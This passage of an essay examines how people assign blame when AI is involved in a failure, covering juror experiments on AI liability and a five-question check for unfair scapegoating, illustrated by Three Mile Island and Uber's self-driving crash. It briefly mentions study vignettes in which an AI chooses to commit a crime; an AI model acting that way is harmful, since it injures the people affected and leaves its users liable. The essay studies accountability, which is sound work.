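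Moving blame to the victim is harder to defend. The shop owner's failure to keep backups didn't become more careless when the jurors learned that an AI can't be at fault. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't prevent jurors from shifting blame to the victim.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for providers and users who were careless with generative AI. Under that rule, and with the shares the third juror set, the author would receive $75,000 even if the user had no money. The author would still lose $15,000 because the juror raised the author's own share from 10 to 25 per cent.

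Few jurors in this study found carelessness where there was none, even when they knew that this would get the victim paid. The researchers taught some of them a rule with an all-or-nothing threshold and showed them what each verdict would pay. Of those jurors' 258 verdicts, 10 then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned that rule. One juror reduced a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the claim. The participants all had university degrees and worked alone, whereas real juries are more varied and discuss the case before deciding.

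### Why the results differ

Three differences between the experiments probably explain much of the disagreement.

The first is the wording of the questions. On a scale that runs from one party to the other, people can give one more responsibility only by giving the other less. Separate ratings allow both to be highly blameworthy, as the driver and Uber were. The experiments also asked about different things, since "responsible", "to blame" and "legally at fault" do not mean the same.

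People may judge an AI differently as a team member than as a tool. They expect the human on a team to supervise, so they may hold that person responsible when nobody knows who made the mistake. If a story makes clear that the AI chose to commit a crime, they have a specific reason to blame the AI. An AI that only carries out an order looks more like a tool, and people blame whoever gave the order.

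Finally, people can blame only the parties they are told about. The loan studies left out the bank's managers, and adding the developer to the hacking story reduced the blame on the user. In a real case, whoever writes the first account of a failure largely decides which parties readers will consider.

When an organisation reviews a failure, it should list every party that influenced the work, including the provider and the managers who set the pace, before anyone gives an opinion on who was at fault. Reviewers should then judge each party separately, and divide the fault into percentages only if a court or contract requires it.

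### A check for unfair blame

Five questions, most of them drawn from the conditions for real accountability, help to show whether the person taking the blame deserves it:

1. **Control.** Could they have prevented the harm with controls that worked that day? It helps to imagine a careful colleague in the same position. If the colleague would probably have failed too, the fault lies mostly elsewhere.
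2. **Information.** What could they see before the failure? Reviewers should look at the screens and messages the person had, because everything seems more obvious afterwards.
3. **Time.** How long did a proper check take, and how long did they have after their other work?
4. **Power to refuse.** Could they have stopped the work without being punished for it? What happened to the last person who refused is better evidence than the written policy.
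5. **Who profited.** Who gained money, speed or lower staff costs from the way the work was arranged? Gaining from a risk doesn't prove fault, but those who gained often had a say in the arrangement and should explain it.

If the answer to any of the first four questions favours the person, reviewers should ask who took away the control, information, time or power. If a manager did, much of the blame should move to the manager. If the person did, they have little excuse. Uber's driver, for example, lacked information about the road only because she was looking at her phone.

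| | Operators at Three Mile Island | Uber's safety driver | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Could run the pumps, but had not designed the plant | Could brake or steer at any moment | Chose the software, the brakes and the staffing |
| Information | No direct reading of the water level | A clear view of the road | Knew that drivers used their phones |
| Time | Had to decide quickly, amid many alarms | Two to four seconds, if she had been watching | Months |
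| Power to refuse | Doubtful, under managers who treated safety rules as a nuisance | Could put the phone away, but perhaps not refuse to work alone | Could stop testing |
| Who profited | Managers, who had saved money on testing valves | She gained little beyond her wage and some entertainment | Could run more test cars |

The operators at Three Mile Island come closest to being a moral crumple zone. Uber's driver does not fit that description, although the company was held responsible for too little. The check can therefore also weaken a person's claim to be a scapegoat.

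Managers should not apply the check to their own decisions, since clearing the operator may implicate the manager. The person under suspicion should see the draft findings and be able to add missing facts, such as a warning they gave months earlier. If the organisation has to name someone publicly before the review is finished, it should say which questions are still open.
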